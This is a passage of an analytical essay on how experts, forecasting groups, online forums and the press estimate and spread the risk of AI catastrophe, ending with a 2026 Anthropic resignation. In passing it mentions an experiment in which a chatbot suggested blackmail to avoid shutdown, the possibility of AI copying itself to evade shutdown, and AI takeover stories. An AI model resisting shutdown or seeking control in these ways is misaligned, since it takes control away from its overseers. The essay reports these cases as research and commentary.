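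The rows measure different things. An AI that took permanent control but left everyone alive would count in the third row but not in the first two. The Harvard audience also chose to attend an event on AI risk, so its 50% can't be taken to represent any wider group. Lists of famous people's estimates are even harder to compare. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that people define doom differently. Its list runs from below 0.01% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, with Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20% and Yudkowsky above 95%.

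Among the AI researchers, the mean was 16.2%, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high numbers. The median has been at least 5% in every AI Impacts survey from 2016 to 2023. Respondents who had thought little about the subject also gave 5%, but their answers are hardly careful forecasts. Researchers who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher answers.

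Grace lists other reasons for caution. Some respondents' written comments mention harms other than extinction, so a headline about a "5% chance of extinction" may misdescribe what they meant. In another group's experiment, people first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower. AI Impacts replies that anyone who meant a tiny fraction of a percent would probably have entered 0% or 1% in its survey, not 5%. That is somewhat persuasive, but people with firm estimates wouldn't change them a millionfold because of the examples or the answer format.

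*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, suggests that a single number may be the wrong way to express the probability of catastrophe. If a die has a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides we haven't seen, the chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. A single figure hides how much of the uncertainty comes from the unseen sides, and CSET thinks most of the uncertainty about AI risk is of this kind.

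### When skeptics and worried experts worked together

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 skeptics and 11 people concerned about AI to find out why informed people disagree so much about its risks (*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*). Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all experts in the field, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by other members of the effective altruism community.

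Over eight weeks, the skeptics and the concerned participants read background material, debated online and held video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31. Each group learned to summarize the other's arguments well, but their estimates of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 hardly converged.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
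|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Even the fall from 25% to 20% had little to do with the skeptics. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

The timing of AGI doesn't explain most of the gap. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median skeptic expected this by 2450. The groups also disagreed about how often AI would develop lethal goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

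These differences came from how the two groups thought about the future. The skeptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the fact that more intelligent species have often driven others to extinction, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. Each group had chosen a reference class, and neither could show that its choice was the right one.

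Participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. On average, the institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups. The same result might not persuade both groups, because demonstrations of dangerous behavior would move the skeptics most, while the concerned group cared more about progress in alignment research.

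The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The skeptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a collapse in population or very low human well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%. Some skeptics also said that a 1% risk was high. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later published the project in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). The project included only 22people, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show what experts in general think. But it suggests that the disagreement isn't mainly due to a lack of time or a failure to understand the other side.

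### What a short timeline changes

LEAP's 2026 survey gives the most direct evidence of how experts relate the speed of AI progress to its danger. Experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe killing more than 10% of people in two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical work.

| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
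|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that rapid progress raises the risk because governments and society have less time to adapt. But part of the fivefold difference by 2100 may arise simply because extremely capable AI is certain to arrive this century in the rapid scenario and might never arrive in the slow one.

Changing a person's timeline affects their overall estimate less than the fivefold difference suggests. If we ignore everything between the two conditions, someone who thinks rapid progress is 10% likely should give a 2.8% chance of catastrophe by 2100. Raising the chance of rapid progress to 50% brings that to 6%. This increase is large, but small compared with the gap between the skeptics and the concerned group, both of which agreed that powerful AI was coming.

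Carlsmith describes how rapid progress could affect the later premises. Researchers would see fewer small failures before the large ones, upheaval elsewhere in society would make it harder to respond, and a six-month lead would put a company further ahead of its rivals in capability. If an early arrival raised his third and fifth premises from 40% to 50% and the fourth from 65% to 75%, the total would rise from 7.9% to 14%, with the first premise at 100% in both cases.

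The speed of progress around AGI may matter more than the date itself. If AGI arrived in 2030 after several years of steady improvement, people would have had time to study systems almost as capable, but if it arrived in 2045 after a sudden jump, they might have had only months. An early AGI would also probably resemble today's systems, so tests on those systems would be better evidence about it than about a later AGI, whether the results were reassuring or alarming.

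The probability of catastrophe depends heavily on whether a serious AI accident would make people act. Carlsmith points out that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power. Soares answers that COVID-19 did trillions of dollars in damage without ending risky research on viruses, and he doubts that AI would cause damage on that scale without going on to kill everyone.

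A short timeline also makes it less likely that such a warning comes first. LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. If one happens, they gave only a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. Faster AI progress would presumably bring both the warning and AGI sooner, but someone who expects AGI by 2031 shouldn't count on an accident early enough to change how companies build AGI.

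## How forums select their members and arguments

Open Philanthropy staff and other effective altruists recommended all the worried participants in the 2023 collaboration with skeptics. Many people in that movement follow AI through LessWrong and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, where estimates of the chance of doom are higher than elsewhere. Those estimates deserve extra weight if the forums attract people who understand the danger well, but less weight if they attract people who already fear AI and then show them mostly one side of the debate.

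### How large the gap is

LessWrong users survey themselves most years. The *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* was due to close on January 8, 2026, but *Surveys*, the site's list of these surveys, shows no results from it. The latest results therefore come from the survey that opened in December 2024, which had 279 respondents. In late 2025, *Quick Polls on AI Timelines* asked EA Forum users by what year they saw a 50% chance of reaching each of several milestones.

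| Group | Milestone | Median year | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong users, 2023 | AI can do the intellectual tasks that human experts do | 2030 | 425 |
| LessWrong users, 2023 | Singularity | 2040 | 397 |
| LessWrong users, 2024 | Singularity | 2040 | 201 |
| EA Forum users, late 2025 | AI can do the intellectual tasks that human experts do | 2035 | Not stated |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | AI can fully automate over 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy | 2033 | 59 |
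| AI researchers, 2023 | HLMI | 2047 | 1,714 |

The two surveys from late 2023 allow the closest comparison. LessWrong users gave 2040 as the date of the singularity, which usually means the point when change becomes too fast to predict. That is a more extreme event than HLMI, yet they expected it seven years before AI researchers expected HLMI. The 2030 date is less informative because some respondents argued that GPT models already met the description.

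Even so, most of these people don't expect AGI in the near term. About 15% of voters in the EA Forum poll expected it by 2030. Among the AI safety leaders, 22% gave it at least even odds of arriving by 2030, and 73% by 2035. Their median was 2033, the same as Metaculus users' that month.

Estimates of catastrophe are harder to compare because the surveys covered different outcomes. In a companion poll on the EA Forum, the median estimate for a mass loss of life was 15%, but only 12 people answered. The AI safety leaders gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. LessWrong's 2024 survey had a median of 30% from 236 answers, but for a global catastrophe of any kind. The median AI researcher gave 5% for extinction or a similar outcome from AI, although AI Impacts also found that between a third and a half of researchers gave 10% or more. A forum user who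 gives 15% is therefore well above the typical researcher, but many in the field give comparable estimates.

These figures may overstate what forum users as a whole believe. The organizer of the EA Forum polls suspected that people who work on AI were more likely to vote, and that they expect AGI sooner. In LessWrong's 2024 survey, 27% of respondents had written a post that reached the front page, a share too high to be true of ordinary visitors. The problem is worse in the leaders' survey because, as one commenter observed, people who think AGI is very far away have little reason to become AI safety leaders.

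High estimates don't prove that forum members overweight doom, either. Members overweight it only if they give it more probability than the evidence warrants, and the outside groups could be wrong instead. Superforecasters and AI researchers both underestimated recent progress, and Epoch AI found that people with short timelines forecast 2025's benchmarks about as well as everyone else. A case against the forums needs evidence that members would give high estimates even if the danger were small, and several mechanisms could lead them to do so.

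### Who joins and who leaves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, described one way that groups select their members in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (2007). The fastest molecules escape first from a hot liquid, so the average energy of the rest falls. Similarly, after a scandal or a failed prediction, a group's most doubtful members leave first. Those who remain are more convinced on average, although nobody has changed their mind, and they have lost the people who used to restrain them.

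Suppose a forum's five members put the chance of doom at 2%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%. The median is 20%. If the two least worried members lose interest and leave, the median rises to 40%, even though nobody has changed their estimate. A visitor who compared the two medians might think members had found new evidence of danger.

Yudkowsky's examples were cults and the followers of the novelist Ayn Rand. Testing the idea on AI forums would require following the same users for years, which LessWrong's surveys don't do. The number of respondents fell from 558 in 2023 to 279 in 2024, while the median date for the singularity stayed at 2040. If many doubters had been leaving, we might expect the date to have moved earlier. But one year is a short time, and the organizer put less effort into publicizing the 2024 survey.

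Some skeptics have stayed. In the comments on the EA Forum polls, one user put the chance of AGI by 2035 at much less than 1 in 10,000, arguing that nobody has a correct theory of intelligence and that leading researchers are pursuing incompatible ones. Most people with that view would never bother to write a comment of several hundred words explaining it, as this user did.

Forums probably select their members more through who joins than through who leaves. Someone who finds AI risk silly has little reason to register on LessWrong. This makes the average view on these forums a poor guide to what a typical well-informed person would conclude, but it doesn't show that the members are wrong.

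### Who writes the arguments

In 2023 the forecaster Nuño Sempere, who put the chance of AI doom at about 10%, explained on the EA Forum why very high estimates made him uneasy. His main complaint was that a small, intelligent community had spent years developing arguments for AI risk, and no community had put the same effort into arguments against it.

One of Sempere's colleagues at Samotsvety, a forecasting group, compared the situation to Christian apologetics. Far more people defend Christianity full-time than attack it full-time, so the defenders have an answer to every common objection, and their opponents often haven't heard those answers. A fair-minded newcomer would think the defenders were winning. The colleague added that defenders of evolution, who were right, had built up a similar stock of rebuttals to creationists. People can therefore feel that they are winning every argument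 whether they are right or wrong.

The same colleague worried most about knowledgeable people who lose interest early. A neuroscientist may think that larger neural networks will never gain the relevant abilities, and a policy expert may expect governments to cope. Neither is likely to spend years developing the point. If asked to defend it tomorrow, they would probably do badly against people who had prepared, though they might do much better after several years of work.

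Sempere also describes how some committed believers recruit. They say newcomers all reject the case for doom for different reasons, so each needs a separate conversation. Suppose 20 newcomers each raise a different objection and, after hearing the reply, still give their objection a 10% chance of defeating the argument. Each might reasonably go along with the argument. But nobody has put the objections together, so nobody notices that if they are independent, the chance that at least one defeats the argument is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%.

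Social rewards could skew the arguments further. Sempere finds it suspicious that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area, where much of the movement is based, tend to become more worried. He suspects that leaders there treat belief in short timelines and high risk as a sign of rationality, which would give newcomers a reason to be persuaded and to supply more arguments of the same kind. But people may also move there because they are already becoming more worried, or because they can learn most about AI there.

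He also quotes someone who co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, and later left it. The co-founder said a partly hidden aim of the workshops was to make people afraid of AI and recruit some of them. But a commenter who had attended two workshops said neither seemed dishonest.

Whatever happened there can't explain most of the opinion on LessWrong. Only 18 of the 269 people who answered the question in 2024 had attended a full workshop, and in 2023 more than 80% had never visited the in-person community in California. That community could still influence people who never visited through what its members write.

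### How missing arguments mislead a careful reader

Suppose there are 20 independent and equally strong arguments about doom, ten on each side. Each argument for doom multiplies the odds by 1.5, and each argument against divides them by 1.5. Together they cancel out, so the right factor is 1. But a forum shows its readers nine arguments for doom and three against. A reader who takes these for the whole debate multiplies the odds by

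1.5^9 ÷ 1.5^3 = 1.5^6 ≈ 11.4.

A reader who started at 10% (odds of 1 to 9) ends at odds of 11.4 to 9, or 56%, even though nobody lied and the reader weighed every argument correctly.

Checking the 12 arguments more carefully wouldn't help, because all of them are as strong as they look. The mistake comes from the eight that are missing, seven of which are against doom. A reader who knew that the forum shows 90% of the arguments for doom and 30% of those against could work out that there are ten on each side, but nobody knows those percentages. If only three arguments against doom existed, the forum would look the same, but the right factor would be 1.5^7, or about 17, and the naive reader would underestimate the risk.

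Reading the other side's arguments is a better remedy than guessing at a correction. If a skeptical forum shows nine arguments against doom and three for it, someone who reads both forums will have seen at least nine on each side, and their factor will be between 0.67 and 1.5. This only works if skeptics have developed their arguments as thoroughly as the other side has, which Sempere doubts.

The replies to Sempere suggest what the missing arguments might be. One commenter complained that stories of AI takeover rarely consider how the plan could fail, for instance because the AI couldn't use a suitable laboratory or people cut its power. Some of these obstacles would affect many plans at once, so having many plans might not help the AI as much as it seems. The commenter also quoted Katja Grace's suspicion that in discussions of AI risk "any force that isn't zero is taken to be arbitrarily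 intense". For example, if regulation can't stop every dangerous project, people treat it as worthless, even though it might delay some by years.

### The replies to Sempere

The most detailed reply came from a commenter who thinks the case for extreme risk is very strong. The commenter argued that both sides have had time to find most of the important arguments. On this view, ten times as much effort on one side matters a great deal when people are looking for the tenth argument, but much less when they are looking for the thousandth. In the worked example, the naive reader's factor would fall from 11.4 to 2.25 if the forum came to show ten arguments for doom and eight against.

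This is a good point about general arguments, such as whether intelligent systems would tend to seek power, which people have discussed for decades. It is weaker for arguments about current AI systems, because the evidence changes every few months. Sempere noted that many of the original arguments were about an imagined kind of AI quite unlike today's, and he wasn't sure which of them still applied. The commenter thought modern methods made matters worse, because developers understand little of what happens inside the systems they train.

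The same commenter said that people should examine the arguments directly instead of worrying about hidden ones. That is the right way to judge a given argument, but, as the worked example shows, it doesn't reveal missing arguments. A selection effect is a reason to search for more arguments, and possibly to be less confident until the search is done, but it can't show that any particular argument is bad.

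Selection affects communities on every other subject too. People who think AI is harmless have their own communities, some with large investments in AI. The commenter believed that social pressure against believing in AI doom outside the forums is stronger than the pressure to believe in it inside them, because the idea of machines killing everyone sounds like science fiction. In the commenter's view, people need time and sympathetic company before they can take the idea seriously. Sempere's colleagues had accepted part of this objection. They placed AI risk somewhere between evolutionary biology and obvious crank theories, and acknowledged that successful new scientific theories also begin with a small group of enthusiasts.

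Another reply was that effective altruists and LessWrong users look for flaws in their own arguments more than religious apologists do. They publish critics, including Sempere, and the *AI 2027* forecasters paid one for finding errors. But there is little evidence that they avoid ordinary mistakes. LessWrong's 2024 survey tested for the conjunction fallacy by splitting users into two random groups. One group gave an average chance of 23.1% to certain US government spending cuts, and the other gave 25.9% to the same cuts happening together with certain tariffs. The second figure should have been lower. The difference is small enough to be chance, and both medians were 20%, so the test shows only that these users didn't clearly avoid the error.

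Some of Sempere's critics agreed with him but doubted that his argument should change their estimates. One said that people with estimates near 5% had already allowed for these problems. Sempere was criticizing estimates above 70% or 80%. His argument has more force against those, because someone that confident has to be nearly sure that no good counterargument is missing.

### Who studies the whole case

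Forum members sometimes say that people who engage seriously with the arguments usually come to accept them. The economist Philip Trammell explains in a blog post, *But Have They Engaged with the Arguments?* (2019), that this may be weak evidence that the arguments are right. People who find the early steps of a long argument implausible tend to stop there, so those who reach the end are mostly people who found it plausible all along.

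Imagine that 1,000 people start a book with five chapters, and that in each chapter 30% of the remaining readers give up because a step seems wrong. About 168 finish. If 90% of them accept the conclusion, believers can truthfully report that nine out of ten people who have read the whole case agree with it. But only about 15% of those who started both finished and agreed. The others may have found real flaws or may just have been impatient, and we can't tell which from the 90% figure.

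A fair test would give the full case to people who would normally have stopped before hearing all of it, and the 2023 collaboration came close. The skeptics came to understand the other side's case well, yet their estimates hardly changed. This is strong evidence against the claim that anyone who studies the arguments will accept them. But there were only 11 skeptics, and the organizers had chosen them for their skepticism, so the result isn't evidence that the arguments are wrong.

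### What happens when people who agree talk

Discussion can also change the opinions of people who stay. When members of a group already lean in one direction, talking usually moves them further that way. Psychologists call this group polarization. Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni found in *The Group as a Polarizer of Attitudes* (1969) that French students who already liked Charles de Gaulle liked him more after a discussion, and that their dislike of Americans also grew.

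In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had about 60 people from two Colorado cities, one liberal and one conservative, discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions with others from their own city. Liberal groups generally became more liberal and conservative groups more conservative, even in the opinions members gave privately afterward.

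One explanation is that people hear new arguments mostly from their own side, as in the worked example. Another is that people want to be at least as committed as those around them. But opinions don't consistently become more extreme in James Fishkin's deliberative polls, which mix people with different views and provide moderators and balanced reading.

These studies had people discuss other subjects in person, so they are only indirect evidence about AI forums. LessWrong differs in ways that could help or hurt. It has separate votes for a comment's quality and for agreement with it, so readers can reward an argument they reject. In the 2024 survey, 36% of those who answered said they were very comfortable speaking the truth against social pressure, and 14% said they weren't comfortable at all. The survey's organizer didn't believe that so many were good at it. But members can read the forum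 every day for years, whereas the Colorado groups met only once.

To measure polarization on AI, researchers could record people's estimates when they join a forum and again a year later, and compare the change with that of similar people who didn't join. Without that comparison, a rise might just reflect a year of impressive AI progress.

### One opinion counted many times

Few people can evaluate every part of the case for doom, so most rely partly on someone who knows more. This is sensible as long as they remember where the opinions came from. Suppose a reader doubles their estimate of the odds of doom for each expert who is worried about AI. Ten worried experts should multiply the odds by 2^10, or 1,024, if they reached that view independently, but only by 2 if nine of them got it from the tenth.

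Many LessWrong users have read Yudkowsky, but most survey respondents were less pessimistic than he is. In 2024, 55% of those who answered had read at least three-quarters of the Sequences, a long series of essays mostly by him, and 22% had first found the site through his Harry Potter fan fiction. Yudkowsky puts the chance of doom above 95%, whereas three-quarters of the respondents put the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause at 65% or less.

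A commenter on Sempere's essay described how they defer to experts. They found the arguments of highly worried experts persuasive, then lowered their estimate because of concerns like Sempere's, and ended up near 5%. The commenter worried that experts who know readers will discount high estimates have an incentive to give higher ones. Someone replied that this incentive could exist but that they didn't see people acting on it.

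The person who gave that reply also thought 5% was suspiciously popular. The factors behind the risk are uncertain by many orders of magnitude, so we might expect some people to answer 0.1% or 0.001%, but hardly anyone on the forum does. People may be using 5% to mean "I can't rule it out". If so, the forum's many 5% estimates reflect less independent thinking than they seem to, and some members would accept 1% just as readily.

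### Is doom always just around the corner?

In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a June 2025 LessWrong post, Michael "Valentine" Smith argued that the community's fear has an emotional source. Smith co-founded CFAR and mostly left the LessWrong scene in 2018. He expected people to say in 2028 that timelines had turned out a little longer but that AGI was "actually just around the corner". A friend of his had compared this pattern to a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to rise forever.

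Smith's parents had lived through warnings about unbreathable air and a population collapse, and his father thought people projected their fear of death onto the world. In Smith's version of this idea, which he wasn't sure was right, very early trauma makes some people see the world as terrifying, and their terror grows when they meet others who feel the same. He accepted that AI poses a real problem, but criticized the movement for spending two decades trying to frighten people into action without offering a future to hope for.

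Smith proposed that the community stop and reconsider its focus on doom if the situation in January 2028 still felt "basically like it does today". The first reply objected that most people with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 the most likely period, so they already expected a quiet 2028. *AI 2027*, which Smith used as his reference point, had an unusually short timeline.

Suppose a skeptic gives transformative AI a 2% chance of arriving before 2028 and a typical forum user gives it 5%. If it doesn't arrive, the evidence favors the skeptic by a factor of only about 1.03 (0.98 to 0.95), so the forum user has almost no reason to reconsider. Lifland and colleagues now give a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually everything before 2028. If that doesn't happen, the evidence would favor the skeptic by a factor of between 1.5 and 2.8. That would be a good reason to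 trust their dates less, but it would be little evidence about whether AGI would be dangerous when it came.

The test's main weakness is that Smith, as he admitted, couldn't define "basically like it does today". If the phrase refers to what AI can do, the world had already changed a great deal by December 2026, when AI was helping to prove famous conjectures. If it means that no disaster has happened, most worried people would have predicted that too. One commenter expected both sides to feel vindicated in 2028. Setting a date to reconsider is still a good idea, but the forecasters need to write down beforehand which measurements would change their minds.

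The forecast dates don't fit the image of a loop very well. Lifland's median for AGI was 39 years away in 2021 and six years away in April 2025, whereas a prophecy that is always just around the corner would stay about the same distance away. Smith's claim is mainly about the tone of discussion, however, which the surveys don't measure. He mentioned people who wonder whether to have children because of AI, but in LessWrong's 2024 survey a third of respondents planned to have children or have more, and another 27% were undecided.

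The theory about trauma is harder to assess, as Smith said. It could explain the opposite view equally well, since someone who can't bear to think about death has a motive to decide that AI is harmless. The theory therefore gives us no reason to favor either view.

### The comparison with failed prophecy

People who compare AI forums to doomsday cults often have in mind *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), a study by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. It describes a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area woman who predicted a great flood for December 21, 1954, and expected flying saucers to rescue her followers. According to the book, when neither came, committed members believed more strongly and began to seek converts. Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with events.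 In his view, winning converts would make the failed belief easier to keep.

If that were the normal reaction to failure, a missed AI date might make the forums more alarmed. But Thomas Kelly challenges the story in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), using newly opened archives. He found that the group had been seeking converts well before its predicted date, that most members soon gave up the belief, and that Martin herself recanted. The researchers also interfered. Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted he had helped bring about the events the book describes.

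Kelly's findings remove the best-known evidence that a failed prophecy can strengthen belief, but groups can survive a failed prophecy in other ways. William Miller's followers expected Christ to return in 1844, and many left when he didn't. Some who stayed decided that the date was right but the event had taken place in heaven, and they helped found the Seventh-day Adventist Church. This fits Yudkowsky's account, in which the doubters leave, and doesn't require anyone to believe more strongly than before.

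AI forecasters differ from Miller in important ways. They give probabilities, explain how the disaster would happen, and revise their dates in public, in both directions. Many researchers outside the forums also see a substantial risk. The similarities are mostly social. Like Miller's followers, forum members may have friends, jobs and a sense of purpose that depend on the belief, which makes it hard to give up. This is a reason to look closely at how they respond to evidence against their theory, such as a failed forecast or a safety method that works better than they expected.

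A belief can have social causes and still be true. Most people who believe the Earth orbits the Sun learned it from teachers and never checked. But social causes can make a group's belief weaker evidence. If 90% of a forum's members would be alarmed in a world where AI was very dangerous, and 60% in a world where it wasn't, finding a typical member alarmed should multiply the odds of danger by 1.5. If 90% would be alarmed in either world, the factor is 1, and readers should keep the estimate they would have had without the forum rather than lower it.

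## How alarming forecasts spread through social media and the press

Most people never visit an AI forum and come across its forecasts in headlines, videos or shared posts. Editors, users and ranking software select these forecasts from many others. If alarming forecasts are more likely to be selected, they will make up a larger share of what readers see than of what forecasters produce, even if every report is accurate.

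### What people click on and what they share

Small differences in appeal can have large effects once a website ranks its content. Editors at Upworthy, a news site famous for its clickbait, commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story. The site then showed a few of them to random visitors and counted the clicks. If a site then shows only the winner, a headline that got 2% more clicks than the others in the test is the one every reader sees.

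*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) used these tests to measure how wording affects clicks when the story stays the same. It analyzed 12,448 experiments from 2013 to 2015, covering 53,699 headlines and about 2.8 million clicks. In a headline of average length, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. The average click rate was 1.39%, so one more negative word would raise it to about 1.42%.

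*Linguistic effects on news headline success* (Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues, 2023) compared 24,333 pairs of headlines from the same archive. It also found that negative words helped, but found no clear effect from positive ones. Its model, which used only features such as emotion, length and pronouns, picked the more successful headline 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Robertson and colleagues found that words associated with fear slightly reduced clicks, contrary to their prediction. Sad words increased clicks, and angry words had no clear effect. Robertson and colleagues suggest that fear and anger may matter more for sharing than for clicking, because clicking is private, while sharing is public and lets people show others what they care about.

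Negativity does seem to have a larger effect on sharing. In *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media*, Watson, van der Linden and colleagues (2024) matched 95,282 articles from four British and American news sites with 579 million posts on Facebook and Twitter. Users shared negative articles 1.91 times as much as others. The increase was 98% on Facebook and 34% on Twitter. If 10 of every 100 articles about AI were alarming, and people shared those 1.91 times as often as the rest, alarming articles would make up 17.5% of the shared links. The study was observational, so negative articles may differ from others in ways that the statistical controls missed.

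Moral language may also help a post spread. *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (Brady, Wills and colleagues, 2017) studied 563,312 messages about three divisive political issues and found that each word that was both moral and emotional was associated with a 20% increase in sharing. But a meaningless measure can produce a similar pattern. Burton and colleagues, quoted in MindBlog's *Reconsidering evidence of moral contagion in online social networks* (2022), found that the number of X's, Y's and Z's in tweets "predicted" more sharing in four of six datasets.

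In *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025) published their plan in advance, repeated the original analysis on 849,266 messages, and found a 15% increase. Pooling 27 studies from five laboratories gave an increase of 12%, with a margin of error from 6% to 19%. The pattern is real, though smaller than it first appeared. But repeating the analysis doesn't fully answer Burton's objection, because moral words could reliably accompany popular posts without making them popular.

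In some studies, however, positive content was shared more than negative content. *The Asymmetric Influence of Emotion in the Sharing of COVID-19 Science* found that each positive word in a tweet about COVID research was associated with 7.5% more retweets, while negative words made no difference. Watson and colleagues also cite a study of Dutch news in which positivity predicted sharing better than negativity did. Whether bad news spreads further seems to depend on the subject and the audience.

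None of these studies is about AI forecasts, and there is little direct evidence on those. *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) describes one example, a video by the YouTuber Drew Spartz about an experiment in which an Anthropic chatbot suggested it could resort to blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in the research paper. It went on to get 10 million views, but without a comparison group we can't tell how many of them the new title brought in.

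Money also affects what people see. The nonprofit ControlAI got just over 8,000 views in total on its own channel's videos in 2025 and early 2026, but one paid collaboration with a YouTuber got 1.6 million. The Future of Life Institute, another safety group, planned to spend $100,000 a month on such content. On the other side, political groups backed by Meta and OpenAI campaign against the people they call "doomers".

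### Availability cascades

Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein use the term "availability cascade" for a loop in which repetition makes a risk seem more likely. People who often hear about a risk can easily recall examples, so they find it plausible and mention it to others, who then hear about it more often too. Once started, the loop needs no new evidence, and it can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, applies the idea to AI and stresses that the original claim need not be false.

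Popularity itself may add to the alarm. PsyPost reports that Curtis Puryear and colleagues found that posts about possible threats to society became more likely to provoke outrage as they went viral.

An information cascade can spread alarm even when everyone reasons well. Suppose AI is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and each person privately sees one clue, which is right two times out of three. The first two people see clues that point to danger, and both say so. Each clue doubles the odds of danger, which are now 4 to 1. The third person's clue points to safety and halves the odds to 2 to 1, which still favor danger, so they also say "dangerous". So does everyone afterward, whatever their own clue. A hundred people end up agreeing based on two clues. If AI is safe, the first two clues will both be misleading one time in nine.

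In *The contagion of fear* (The Observation Deck, 2026), the computer engineer Bryan Cantrill worries that the number of frightened experts "becomes its own kind of evidence". The example supports him, but reassurance can spread the same way just as easily. If the first two clues happen to be reassuring, the other 98 people may keep their worrying clues to themselves.

### A delay that grew in the press

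The press can also make a forecast sound more reassuring than it is. In January 2026, after *AI 2027* updated its dates, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the new forecast was for AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s, "as opposed to 2027", and for superintelligence to arrive in 2034.

This compared two different kinds of date. The year 2027 had been close to the authors' most likely year, while the new dates were medians. The invented forecaster described earlier has a most likely year of 2027 and a median of 2035, so a newspaper using the same method could report an eight-year delay even though the forecaster hadn't changed their mind.

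The *AI 2027* team had moved its dates later, but by less than the article implied. A reader who compared 2034 with the year in the scenario's title would infer a seven-year delay. Since the scenario's publication, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI had moved two to three years later, and Eli Lifland's three to four. The comparison is rough because AGI and superintelligence are different milestones. In April 2026 the team moved its dates earlier.

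A careful reader could have noticed the problem from the article itself, which described 2027 as a "most likely" guess and quoted Kokotajlo saying that the team's timelines "were longer than 2027 when we published". The headline was also at fault for announcing a delay in the possible destruction of humanity, since the new forecast gave no date for that.

The scenario's format contributed to the confusion. In an interview on episode 50 of the podcast AXRP, Lifland explains that a scenario feels "more pressing or real" to readers than an abstract argument. The team wrote two endings partly because they feared that a single ending would make them seem too confident about the outcome. But they gave the story only one timeline and put the year in the title.

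### The Coxon resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent about three years training models, mostly at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence, and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Within hours, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, agreed. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

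By September 13 the first post had 169 million views and 164,000 reposts, or about one repost for every thousand views, according to paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*. Lichtenberg notes that Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. Leike had been more senior than Coxon, so the difference in reach can't reflect expertise.

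Commentators explain the difference in several ways. paddo credits the colleagues who publicly backed Coxon, which had not happened after earlier resignations. Lichtenberg thinks the public was already angry about data centers. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks people had become more receptive to warnings since AI hacked a company and solved famous mathematical problems. Publicity also helped. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive 18 minutes before the thread, and Kokotajlo appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Lambert calls this opportunistic coordination rather than a conspiracy, and thinks nobody involved expected the thread to spread so far. These explanations are all plausible, but one case can't show which mattered most.

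The claim changed as people repeated it. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, warns that people can easily drop Coxon's "could" and so turn a possibility into a predicted date. People also conflated Coxon's statement with Hubinger's. Coxon described what people in the industry thought could happen by 2030, while Hubinger gave a personal probability for the period to 2036. Cantrill attributed the 10% figure to both of them, but Lambert traces it to Hubinger.

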